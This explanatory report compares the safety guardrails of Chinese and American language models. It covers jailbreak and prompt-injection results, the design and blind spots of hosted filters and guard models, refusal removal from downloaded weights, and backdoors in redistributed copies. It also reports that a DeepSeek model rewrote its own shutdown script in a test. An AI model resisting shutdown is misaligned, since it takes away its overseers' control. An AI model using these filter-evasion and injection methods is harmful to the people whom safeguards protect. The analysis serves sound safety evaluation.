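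K3 was more capable than GLM-5.2, scoring 32% on ExploitBench compared with 24%. GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% in CAISI's own assessment, so its score varies a little between evaluations. But K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The most cyber-capable models achieved it in 20 tasks on average.

The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the most cyber-capable American models step 28.5. In separate work, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 progressed much like Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

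K3 completed the whole attack in one of 10 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. The two best American models succeeded six and seven times out of 10. The simulated network had no active defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would usually be harder to attack.

This assessment can't be used to compare guardrails between countries because, as in CAISI's capability tests, the American models had their system-level safeguards switched off so that the institutes could measure their capabilities. It does show that K3's lack of refusals is more dangerous than GLM-5.2's, because K3 is more capable.

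### GLM-5.3 and a competitor's test

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company held back the weights for two weeks so that vetted security partners could evaluate the model.

On 29 September Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. If 64% is the rate for a single attempt and attempts are independent, three tries would be enough to succeed at least once about 95% of the time:

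$$1-(1-0.64)^3\approx 0.95$$

Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in showing that closed models are safer. Their result still fits the findings of CAISI and SaferAI, which have no models to sell and both saw GLM-5.2 help with offensive cyber work. The contrast with Claude is harder to interpret, because it includes the effect of Anthropic's filters.

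CAISI tried public jailbreaks on GLM-5.2 with openly malicious requests, while Anthropic used its own selection of techniques on GLM-5.3. Because the tests differed, the results don't show that Z.ai's guardrails got worse between versions. GLM-5.2 might have failed Anthropic's tests just as often.

### Whether newer versions refuse more

Concordia AI began tracking such changes in late 2025. Its first monitoring report, for the third quarter of that year, covers models from 15 developers, including DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The report combines measures of each model's dangerous capabilities with its safety scores to produce a risk index.

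The index stayed low for the GPT and Claude families. The index for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose early on and then fell for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. Models generally became more capable over this period, so the fall probably reflects, at least partly, better safeguards. The highest index of any model still rose over the year, by 31% for cyberattacks and 38% for biology.

Few models from any country did well on the underlying tests. In a test with 31 jailbreak methods, 40% of models scored above 80 out of 100 and 20% scored below 60. Only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80. On one set of harmful biology questions, 40% of models refused more than four-fifths of the prompts, but on another set only 15% did. Refusals of harmful chemistry questions had barely improved in a year. Overall, open-weight models were about as safe as closed ones, which suggests Claude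 and GPT's strong results are not typical of closed models.

The 2026 results don't form a single trend either. They depend more on the developer than on the country:

- Moonshot improved a great deal. In the content test by Tong and colleagues, jailbreaks worked on Kimi K2 18.0% of the time and on K2.5 only 0.7% of the time.
- Meta went backwards on the same test, from 4.3% for Llama 3.3 to 30.5% for Llama 4 Maverick.
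- Alibaba's open models did slightly worse too, going from 4.7% for Qwen2.5-72B to 8.8% for Qwen3-235B.
- DeepSeek left at least one public jailbreak working from V3.2 to V4 Pro.

All the percentages in this list come from the same set of old, public jailbreaks. They show whether a developer had protected its model against known attacks, and the models might have ranked differently against a newer attack.

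### Chinese models and Nemotron, property by property

The study that Ubicloud commissioned also includes a recent American open-weight model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. As a cloud company, Ubicloud has a commercial interest in the results. The testers used Claude Opus 4.8 to help run the study and write it up, although Claude was one of the models tested and got the best results.

Nemotron and Kimi K2.6 failed about equally often overall against the study's new attacks, but in different ways. The table gives the number of successful attacks out of those attempted.

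| New attacks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 | Nemotron 3 Ultra | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 1 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Injected instructions | 3 of 12 | 9 of 15 | 11 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Extracting secrets | 0 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 14 | 11 of 12 |

Nemotron resisted jailbreaks better than either Chinese model but was the worst at ignoring injected instructions. Each rate is based on about 12 attempts, so the outcome of one attempt changes it by roughly eight percentage points, and the gap between Kimi and Nemotron on jailbreaks could easily be due to chance.

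Standard tests of injected instructions gave almost the opposite result. Nemotron scored 99.4 out of 100, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 59.0 after failing eight of 10 cases from AgentDojo, the public test that CAISI had used in 2025. Nvidia may have trained Nemotron against public attacks without making it much more resistant to new ones. A company choosing a model for an agent that reads outside email would learn little from the standard score alone.

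### Results by model and property

Percentages in this table can't be compared across tests, because the requests, attacks and graders differ. The last column lists which models, if any, can be compared within each test.

| Model | Property | Result | Tester or source | Can be compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Plain harmful requests | Refused 100% | Struppek and colleagues | No other model tested |
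| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Jailbreaks | 98% to 100% ASR | Struppek and colleagues | No other model tested |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Injected instructions | 5 of 12 new attacks worked | Ubicloud | Kimi K2.6 and Nemotron, roughly |
| Kimi K2.5 | Jailbreaks, harmful content | 0.7% ASR | Tong and colleagues | Llama 4 Maverick, GLM-4.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Jailbreaks | 5 of 12 new attacks worked | Ubicloud | DeepSeek V4 Pro and Nemotron, roughly |
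| Kimi K3 | Exploit development | Safeguards did not prevent it; no rate | UK AISI and CAISI | Not comparable: American filters were off |
| GLM-5.2 | Malicious cyber requests | Refused most, with or without jailbreaks | CAISI | DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | Sensitive biology questions | Answered fewer than other Chinese models | CAISI | DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | Exploit development | Refused 0 of 10 tasks | CAISI | Not with American services, which had filters |
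| GLM-5.2 | Agent hijacking | No public attack worked | CAISI | DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber and biology tasks | Refused none | SaferAI, via The Next Web | Not with Claude, which may have had filters |
| GLM-5.3 | Attacks on cyber safeguards | 64% to 100% ASR | Fasano and colleagues | Not with Claude, which had filters |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Jailbreaks, harmful content | 30.5% ASR | Tong and colleagues | Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 |
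| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Injected instructions | 11 of 12 new attacks worked | Ubicloud | DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, roughly |

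## Filters around hosted models and refusals inside the weights

In DeepSeek's own tests, jailbreaks got unsafe answers from the same R1 weights 85.9% of the time without DeepSeek's filter and 4.3% of the time with it. A model's test result can therefore depend more on how the tester accessed the model than on its safety training. In 2026, Struppek and colleagues attacked DeepSeek V4 Pro through DeepSeek's API, while CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without filters.

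### A request's path through a hosted service

When someone asks a hosted chatbot to write malware, the host can check the request against a list of keywords or run it through a guard model, and reject it before it reaches the chatbot's model. This takes little compute, but a host that filters only requests has to guess how the model would answer, and may miss a request that the user has disguised.

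If the request passes, the model receives it together with the host's system prompt. The model can still refuse, because refusals are trained into its weights.

If the model complies, the host can still check the answer. Disguised requests are less of a problem here, because working malware looks much the same however the user asked for it. The host can either wait for the full answer, which delays the reply, or check the text as the model writes it. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, describes a version of Alibaba's guard model Qwen3Guard for each option. One reads a complete prompt or answer, and the other rates the text so far after every new token, so the host can cut an answer off partway.

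The host can also monitor accounts and suspend, for example, a user who has sent 40 versions of the same request. Little is public about how Chinese hosts do this. In its *Model Mechanism and Training Methods*, DeepSeek describes safety training data, internal risk management and attacks by its own testers. It doesn't mention account monitoring, though it may still do some.

### The same request on a downloaded copy

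When the same person runs the weights on a private machine, the request goes straight to the model and the answer comes straight back, with nobody checking either. The user writes the system prompt, can read all of the model's reasoning and can retry as often as they like without anyone noticing.

Many people use open-weight models through a company that downloads the weights and sells access to them. That company can add filters, but it doesn't have to.

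| Protection | Developer's own service | Copy hosted by another company | Copy on a private machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on the request | If the developer runs one | If the host installs one | If the user installs one |
| Refusals trained into the weights | Yes | Yes, unless the host alters them | Yes, unless the user alters them |
| Check on the answer | If the developer runs one | If the host installs one | If the user installs one |
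| Account monitoring | Possible | Possible | None |
| Fix for a new jailbreak | Reaches every user at once | Depends on the host | Depends on the user |

On a private machine, the user decides whether to install a filter. A parent or a small business might install one, but the criminals it is meant to stop won't.

A developer can be sure its filters will stay around a model only if it doesn't publish the weights. Rahmoune (2026) reports in *Craintes sur l'IA* that DeepSeek is now moving to limit its open releases.

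### How DeepSeek's filter works

DeepSeek published a safety evaluation of R1 in 2025 with the *Nature* version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1*. The paper describes a "risk control system" on the company's official services. After each exchange, the system compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the message and R1's answer to another model, DeepSeek-V3, to check the answer against 11 safety standards. The system may then retract the exchange, depending on V3's verdict.

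The keyword step saves money because V3 reviews only a fraction of the traffic. But if a harmful request contains none of the listed words, V3 never reviews the answer.

The standards cover weapons, drugs, hacking, fraud, self-harm and discrimination. They also require answers to comply with local policies and forbid teaching people to bypass network restrictions, so the filter enforces some Chinese rules as well as more widely shared ones. DeepSeek recommends that other companies hosting R1 build a similar system and adapt the standards. It published the full instructions it gives V3 but only described the keyword list.

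### R1 with and without the filter

For its main test, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. For the jailbreak test, it combined these questions at random with 2,232 jailbreak templates. GPT-4o then sorted the responses into unsafe answers, safe answers and refusals. A block by the filter counted as a refusal. DeepSeek says people agreed with more than 95% of GPT-4o's labels in a sample.

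The table gives percentages of all responses. The remainder were safe answers.

| Model | Unsafe, plain questions | Refused, plain questions | Unsafe, jailbreaks | Refused, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2 | 5.6 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| R1 with filter | 8.5 | 27.3 | 4.3 | 87.3 |
| V3 alone | 17.6 | 8.1 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| V3 with filter | 5.3 | 25.4 | 2.3 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8 | 5.4 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
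| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 17.1 | 30.4 | 57.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 3.6 | 26.2 | 21.9 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 50.4 | 12.1 | 79.8 |

R1 was the least safe model in both tests without the filter, but with it, R1 gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than any of the American models.

The filter stopped about 95% of the unsafe answers to jailbreaks ($1-4.3/85.9$) but only about 66% of those to plain questions ($1-8.5/25.2$). This may be because jailbreaks are long and full of suspicious words, so they match the keyword list more often. Jailbroken answers may also be more blatantly harmful and therefore easier for V3 to detect.

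The filter also blocked some safe answers. On plain questions, the share of safe answers fell from 69.2% to 64.2%. If the filter did nothing except turn answers into refusals, it blocked

$$\frac{69.2-64.2}{69.2}\approx 7\%$$

of the safe ones. All of these questions concerned sensitive subjects. The rate for everyday questions is probably much lower, since most of them would not match the keyword list, but DeepSeek did not report it.

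DeepSeek's paper doesn't make clear that some of its conclusions depend on the filter. It reports that R1 performs "exceptionally well" on questions about illegal behaviour, where its unsafe rate was 6.6% with the filter. Without the filter, which downloaded copies of R1 lack, the rate was 28.9%, the worst of any model in the test.

DeepSeek's averages over six public benchmarks have a similar problem. R1 scored 95.0 out of 100 with the filter, just ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 94.6, and 85.9 without it. The whole difference comes from HarmBench, the only one of the six for which DeepSeek published both figures. DeepSeek attributes R1's low HarmBench score to copyright requests, such as those for song lyrics, but these make up only a quarter of the benchmark's text requests. Without the filter, R1 failed on 42% of requests even when the grader saw only its final answers. If DeepSeek used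 the usual mix of requests, at least 17 of those 42 percentage points came from requests unrelated to copyright.

In another test covering 50 languages, the filter raised R1's score from 74.2% to 85.9%, close to Claude's 88.3%. DeepSeek gave five points for a safe answer, four for a refusal and none for an unsafe answer. A service that refused every question would have scored 80%, so part of R1's gain may come from blocking more rather than answering better.

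### Whether the comparison with American models is fair

DeepSeek tested the model separately from the filter only for its own models. It says the other companies' results include the effects of any external filters. Comparing R1's 85.9% with GPT-4o's 30.4% therefore isn't a comparison of the weights alone, and DeepSeek could only guess that strict filtering explained o1's frequent refusals.

DeepSeek concludes that open models, including Qwen, are easier to jailbreak because local copies lack a filter. Its own results don't fit this conclusion well, since jailbreaks worked on Qwen2.5 29.7% of the time, about as often as on GPT-4o. If Qwen ran without a filter, its safety training alone made it about as resistant as an American service, and R1's failure was mainly a problem with R1 rather than with open models in general. If Qwen had a filter, the test shows little about the safety of its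 weights.

The comparison also favours DeepSeek's filter in two ways. The same company chose the keywords and wrote the test questions, so the keyword list may cover those questions unusually well. The jailbreaks were fixed templates that nobody rewrote after seeing what the filter blocked.

In outside tests by FAR.AI, attacks on DeepSeek's hosted V4 Pro nearly always worked, so either DeepSeek's API had no filter like the one described for R1 or the attacks got past it. A company paying for API access shouldn't assume it has the same protection as DeepSeek's chat service.

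Filters from other hosts may do less. PointGuard AI, a security company, tested R1 on Microsoft's Azure cloud and gave it an overall risk score of 8.4 out of 10 without Azure's filters and 8.3 with them, though the filters did help against some specific threats. This is weak evidence about harmful requests, because PointGuard sells its own testing platform and an overall score can hide a large improvement in one area. Still, it is a reason not to assume that all hosted models with filters are equally safe.

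### Concordia AI's test of a newer DeepSeek model

DeepSeek released an updated V4 Pro, called 0813, on 13 August 2026 and paid Concordia AI to assess it. The resulting report, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), appeared in late November. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests. It says DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and that the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results. A paid assessor may still hope for more work from its client, but several of the findings are unflattering to DeepSeek.

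According to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), Concordia AI ran 36 evaluations of the model, of which 16 measured capabilities, 13 behaviour and 7 resistance to attack. They covered cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI compared the model with DeepSeek's April version (0424), GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

The new model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas. It could help people find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some tests and might make laboratory work easier to troubleshoot. According to Le Monde Informatique, these results don't establish that the model could help with every stage of making a biological weapon.

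Concordia AI found the model substantially safer than the April version. It tried to persuade people on harmful topics much less often than before, but still clearly more often than the other models.

The assessors then used adaptive jailbreaks, which change in response to the model's answers. Safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails raised the scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

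These ranges can't simply be subtracted, because the largest fall and the largest gain may belong to different areas. But if both use the same scale, the area that gained 18.2 points had lost at least 40. Even with guardrails, its score remained at least 22 points lower than before the attacks, and possibly as much as 47. In biology, the guardrails may have made up for most or all of the loss.

"With guardrails" here means access through what Concordia AI calls a "guarded API". Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, describes the guardrails as DeepSeek's own, but writes for a little-known news site. Who runs them matters because DeepSeek's customers may already have the company's own guardrails but would have to rebuild any that Concordia AI had added.

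In another test, the model had to work beside a script that would shut it down. It rewrote the script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. A filter for harmful content would be unlikely to flag this, so the guardrails probably included something else, such as extra instructions or a check on the model's actions. The result may not reflect normal use, because the model often showed signs of recognising the test. Faisal reports such signs in 80% of the runs without guardrails.

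With guardrails on, V4 Pro was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models in the assessment. This is reassuring about DeepSeek's guarded service, but it is evidence about the weights only if GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 had similar guardrails. Otherwise, a filter could account for V4 Pro's lead. The results without guardrails are the relevant ones for people who run the weights themselves. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, reports Concordia AI's warning that skilled attackers can get around the safeguards responsible for the model's improvement.

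### Guard models that hosts can install

A company that hosts a Chinese model doesn't have to write its own filter. Alibaba, Meta, OpenAI and the French company Mistral publish the weights of guard models, which can run beside any model. Alibaba may expect hosts to provide part of the protection for Qwen, much as Meta does for Llama.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba trained the whole-text version of Qwen3Guard from its Qwen3 chat models. The guard model receives a safety policy and a conversation, classifies the content as "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and identifies the kind of any harm it finds. For answers, it also identifies whether the answer is a refusal. A host can decide whether to block controversial cases.

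Mistral released Shieldstral on 4 August 2026. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes it as a small model that checks text and images against rules in plain language and runs on a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory. It scores the content, and the host chooses the score at which to block it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also works from a written policy, but it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which takes more time and computing power.

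The accuracy figures below are F1 scores in percent. The figures for refusals and images come from Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, and those for new policies come from a Mistral chart that the news site The Decoder reproduced.

| Guard model | Developer | What it checks | Spotting refusals | Images | Policies absent from Shieldstral's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Alibaba | Prompts and answers | 89.3 to 92.6 | Not applicable | Not given |
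| Llama Guard 4 12B | Meta | Prompts and answers, including images | Not given | 21.9 to 59.9 | Not given |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | OpenAI | Text, against a written policy | 92.3 to 94.9 | Not applicable | 94.1 |
| Shieldstral 3B | Mistral | Text and images, against a written policy | 89.5 to 94.6 | 72.0 to 97.7 | 91.3 |

Mistral, which sells AI services, ran these comparisons, though its own figures put gpt-oss-safeguard ahead of Shieldstral on refusals and new policies. The refusal scores measure how well a guard model detects another model's refusals. This is useful for testers, but a filter has to recognise harm. Llama Guard's low scores are for images only and don't show how well it checks text.

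Scores also depend on whose definition of harm the test uses. On a set of images from the makers of LlavaGuard, another guard model, LlavaGuard scored 81.4 and Shieldstral 72.0. On the other two image tests, Shieldstral led by 18 and 28 points. A guard model probably does best on the categories it was trained on, which may not be the ones a host cares about.

An F1 score combines recall $R$, the share of harmful items that the guard model flags, with precision $P$, the share of flagged items that really are harmful:

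$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An F1 score does not determine the rate of false alarms. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, a filter with an F1 score of 90% could wrongly flag anywhere from 0% to 22% of the harmless ones.

False alarms matter more in a real service, where harmful requests are rare, than on a balanced test. Suppose that 1 request in 100 is harmful, and that a guard model catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. Its F1 score on a balanced test would be 90%, but out of 10,000 real requests it would stop 90 harmful ones and 990 harmless ones. Most hosts would then set the filter to block less, which would let more attacks through.

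None of the four guard models comes with a downloaded copy of DeepSeek, Kimi or GLM, so anyone running one of those models has to install a guard model, connect it and decide how to act on its results. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* states that the company doesn't offer Shieldstral through an API, so customers have to run it themselves. A commercial host can't easily blame cost for leaving out a guard model, since guard models have 3 to 20 billion parameters and a model such as R1 has 671 billion. The host may be more worried about annoying its customers.

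### Adding a filter to a weak model

A host's filter could largely make up for weak refusals. Suppose 98% of attacks get past one model, the low end of FAR.AI's range for V4 Pro, and its host's filter catches 90% of those. About 10% of attacks would then succeed, compared with 8% for an unfiltered model that matches the average CAISI reported for American models in 2025. The figures come from different tests, so the comparison is only an illustration.

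| Set-up | Gets past the model | Gets past the filter | Gets through in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak refusals, filter | 98% | 10% | 9.8% |
| Strong refusals, no filter | 8% | 100% | 8% |
| Strong refusals, filter | 8% | 10% | 0.8% |
| Weak refusals, no filter | 98% | 100% | 98% |

If someone downloads both models and runs them without filters, attacks succeed 98% of the time against the weak model and 8% of the time against the strong one. With its filter, the weak model is nearly as safe as the strong model without one. A filter that caught 92% of the attacks that succeed against the weak model would make the two equally safe.

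The third row assumes that the model and the filter fail independently, so that an attack that beats the model is no more likely than any other to beat the filter. The general formula is

$$P(\text{through})=P(\text{model fails})\times P(\text{filter misses}\mid\text{model fails})$$

and the last term may be much higher than the filter's average miss rate. The tricks that confuse a model, such as encoding a request or presenting it as fiction, can confuse a filter too. The two may also have learned from similar data. DeepSeek built R1 and V3, which reviews R1's answers, from the same base model, and a host that puts Qwen3Guard around Qwen3 has a similar overlap.

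Overlap between the attacks that beat the model and those that the filter misses matters most when the model has strong refusals. The filter may miss all of the 8% of attacks that beat the strong model, in which case the total stays at 8% instead of falling to the 0.8% expected if the two failed independently. Overlap hardly matters for the weak model because nearly every attack beats it. If the filter misses 10% of all attacks, at most 10% can get through.

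The weak model depends almost entirely on the filter. If an attacker learns what the filter looks for and the catch rate drops from 90% to 50%, 49% of attacks get through. Such a drop is plausible. DeepSeek's filter stopped about 95% of R1's unsafe answers to fixed jailbreaks, but when the attacks were adaptive, guardrails made up for less than half of V4 Pro's loss in at least one area. The models and tests differed, but hosts would be unwise to rely on a catch rate measured with fixed attacks.

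Attackers can also try repeatedly. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 64% against the weak model with a filter and 57% against the strong model without one. If the host suspends an account after three failed attacks, the chance against the filtered weak model falls to about 27%, at least until the attacker opens another account. On a downloaded copy of the weak model, the first attempt works 98% of the time.

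## Whether the gap matters once the weights are local

Someone who has a copy of the weights may not need a jailbreak, because they can alter the model until it stops refusing. If this is cheap and works on every model, weaker Chinese guardrails make no difference to anyone prepared to do it. Tests of refusal removal largely support this argument, but it applies only to people who control the weights, and guardrails also affect many people who don't.

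### Refusal removal works on American and Chinese models alike

Two weeks after R1's release, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at FAR.AI retrained four models to comply with harmful requests (*Illusory Safety*, 2025). One was the 70-billion-parameter Llama model into which DeepSeek had distilled R1. The others were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, closed models that customers could fine-tune (train further on their own data). The team scored the answers with StrongREJECT, a test of whether a model refuses and how specific and convincing its harmful answers are.

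At first, all four models refused nearly every request, and Gemini had the highest harmfulness score, at 6%. After retraining, every model scored above 80%.

So closed models had the same weakness if their developers allowed fine-tuning. But Murphy and colleagues note that a simple filter on the answers would have protected the closed models against these attacks. That remedy doesn't work for downloaded copies.

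The FAR.AI post presents the result as a finding about R1, but at the time, the team had retrained only the distilled Llama model. It had tested the full R1 only with jailbreaks, which R1 resisted somewhat less well than the other models.

A high harmfulness score can also exaggerate the danger. One retrained version of the distilled model scored over 93%, but it had stopped reasoning and the quality of its answers had dropped sharply.

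Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) dealt with that problem in *TamperBench*, a larger study led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI. They used nine methods to tamper with 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, all from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. For each model and method, they searched for the most harmful version that kept at least 90% of the original model's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro.

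After tampering, every model's worst-case harmfulness exceeded 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without special protection all scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Llama (American), Qwen (Chinese) and Mistral (French) were within 0.04 of one another, even though Meta had given Llama substantial safety training. The details of Qwen's and Mistral's safety training are unknown.

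Larger models did no better in a preliminary test. After one kind of tampering, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Llama 3 70B scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its smaller version. The test did not include models the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro or Kimi K3.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened against attacks. The most resistant one used TAR, which lowered the worst-case score from 0.88 to about 0.76. But TAR also cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack, a loss few people would accept for such modest protection. About 0.08 of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

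Altering a model used to require expertise. According to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an ordinary user with a cheap laptop can now do it, sometimes in minutes. Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024. The count shows that many people have managed to remove refusals, but not how many people use the models or how good the models are.

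### Why attackers can ignore the best guardrails

A capable attacker can also shop around. Suppose that a task requires capability $c$, that model $i$ has capability $c_i$, and that the attacker can get its help with probability $p_i$. An attacker who picks the best option succeeds with probability

$$P=\max_{i\,:\,c_i\ge c} p_i$$

If three models are all capable enough for an attacker's purpose and help with 5%, 30% and 95% of harmful requests, the attacker will pick the third. Perfecting the safest model's guardrails would not change that. Cutting the worst model's rate from 95% to 20% would lower the attacker's chance of getting help to 30%, because the attacker would switch to the model with the 30% rate.

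Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, describe how one company may judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar model after little evaluation. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, quotes Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable capabilities from malicious people elsewhere once capable models are freely available.

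Attackers' ability to switch to a less guarded model is a strong reason not to expect one developer's guardrails to stop a determined attacker, but a weaker reason for every developer to ignore guardrails. If each developer points to a competitor's weaker guardrails, the weakest ones never improve. The argument also fails when only one available model is good enough for the task, since the attacker can't switch to another.

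If removing refusals lets an attacker bring $p_i$ close to 1 for any downloadable model, the attacker has no reason to look for the one with the weakest guardrails. The best choice is the most capable model the attacker can afford to run. CAISI's judgment that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release therefore matters more to this attacker than the model's resistance to public jailbreaks.

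### Who can remove the guardrails

The argument so far assumes an attacker who controls the weights. Four people can meet the same open-weight model in very different positions.

| Person | Can they remove its refusals? | Do built-in guardrails help? | Most relevant test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attacker with a private copy | Yes | Hardly | Capability after refusal removal |
| Casual misuser | Yes, by downloading an altered copy | Partly | Plain requests and well-known jailbreaks |
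| Ordinary user or child using a company's product | No | Yes, along with the company's filters | Plain requests and long conversations |
| Outsider who plants instructions in documents | No | Yes | Agent hijacking |

### A skilled attacker with a private copy

A skilled attacker can remove a model's built-in refusals with some time and perhaps a small loss of the model's ability. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to refuse almost nothing while keeping its general abilities, so strong safety training did not prevent removal either.

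Casper, O'Brien and colleagues argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make that retraining burdensome. Developers also cannot recall copies of a model such as gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

The cost of running a large model may be a bigger obstacle than its refusals. But a group with enough money can rent the computers, and a somewhat less capable model may be good enough for fraud or ordinary hacking.

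The difference between Chinese and American refusals therefore hardly matters for this attacker. Differences in what the models can do still matter, including any that developers create on purpose by leaving hazardous material out of the training data.

### A casual misuser

A casual misuser might ask a chatbot for help with a scam and give up after a few refusals. Built-in guardrails can stop this person, as long as the person doesn't find a copy of the model altered to refuse less.

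Suppose that a share $q$ of casual misusers use an altered copy that always complies, and that the rest use a model that complies with a share $r$ of their harmful requests. The overall share of requests that succeed is

$$q+(1-q)\,r$$

and the gap between two models with rates $r_1$ and $r_2$ is $(1-q)(r_2-r_1)$. With rates of 8% and 98%, the gap is 90 percentage points if nobody uses an altered copy. It falls to 45 points if half of them do and to 9 points if nine in ten do. Guardrails therefore lose value for this group gradually as altered copies spread.

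Nobody knows the true share, because people who run models privately leave no record with the developer. Michigan Public's evidence is anecdotal. In a pro-ISIS chat room, someone claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted to make scam calls received a recommendation for a tool that removes refusals. Other people have used altered models to make pornography, which is often legal.

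Altered models may also encourage users who have no firm plan, whereas a refusal would at least interrupt the conversation. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at an American counter-terrorism centre, described some of them as cheerfully praising a user's idea of making a bomb.

Model-sharing platforms such as Hugging Face can make altered copies harder to find and, according to the same report, can limit access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes. This wouldn't stop a skilled attacker, but someone with only a casual interest in misuse might not look further.

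### Someone using a company's product

A person who uses a shop's chatbot or a homework app usually has no access to the weights. The company chooses the model, and the model's refusals still work unless the company or a host weakens them. A model with stronger guardrails therefore protects these users better, even if anyone can download it and remove the refusals from their own copy.

A child who asks about self-harm probably isn't using a jailbreak, so the most relevant results are those for plain requests and long conversations. The newest Chinese models often do well on plain requests. In Cisco's 2025 multi-turn tests, however, attacks succeeded between 26% and 93% of the time, depending on the model, and a company choosing a model for the public had good reason to consider that difference. Because those tests were adversarial, they may not predict how a model responds to a distressed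 teenager.

The company can also weaken a model's refusals by accident, even if it only wants to teach the model about its products. Hossain and colleagues found that retraining on harmless material made models more harmful with little loss of ability. Llama 3 8B's average harmfulness score was 0.35 after this kind of retraining, compared with 0.85 after malicious tampering.

Some hardening methods that fail against determined attackers can still help against harmless retraining or weaker tampering. One of the hardened Llama models scored 0.26 after harmless retraining, although malicious tampering affected it about as much as it affected the original model. In another test, which used a much weaker form of malicious tampering, a method called Booster cut the resulting score from 0.56 to 0.07 for Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 for Llama 3's base model.

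A company that adapts a model should retest its refusals, because the developer's published results no longer describe the version its customers are using.

### An outsider who plants instructions

An outsider may hide instructions in an email to make somebody else's agent misbehave. The agent's owner wants it to resist those instructions and has no reason to remove that protection. The outsider can't change the owner's copy of the weights, so they have to get past whatever resistance the developer trained into the model.

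CAISI's hijacking results, which were poor for R1-0528 and much better for GLM-5.2, therefore matter just as much when a company runs the model on its own computers. Local use narrows the other parts of the gap more than this one.

Open weights still let an outsider download the same model and practise attacks on it as often as necessary without a host noticing. An attack that works on the practice copy will probably work on the owner's copy too, unless the owner has changed the model or added other checks.

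An owner who removes a model's refusals, for example to get help with security research, might also unintentionally make the agent more likely to follow planted instructions. *TamperBench* scored how models answered harmful requests but didn't measure how well they resisted hijacking, so it can't show whether this happens.

Another risk comes from altered copies published by strangers, who control the weights until the owner downloads them. Casper and colleagues warn that open models often pass through many hands and that one person along the way could add harmful behaviour, such as a backdoor that stays hidden until triggered. The safest source for a model is usually its developer's page.

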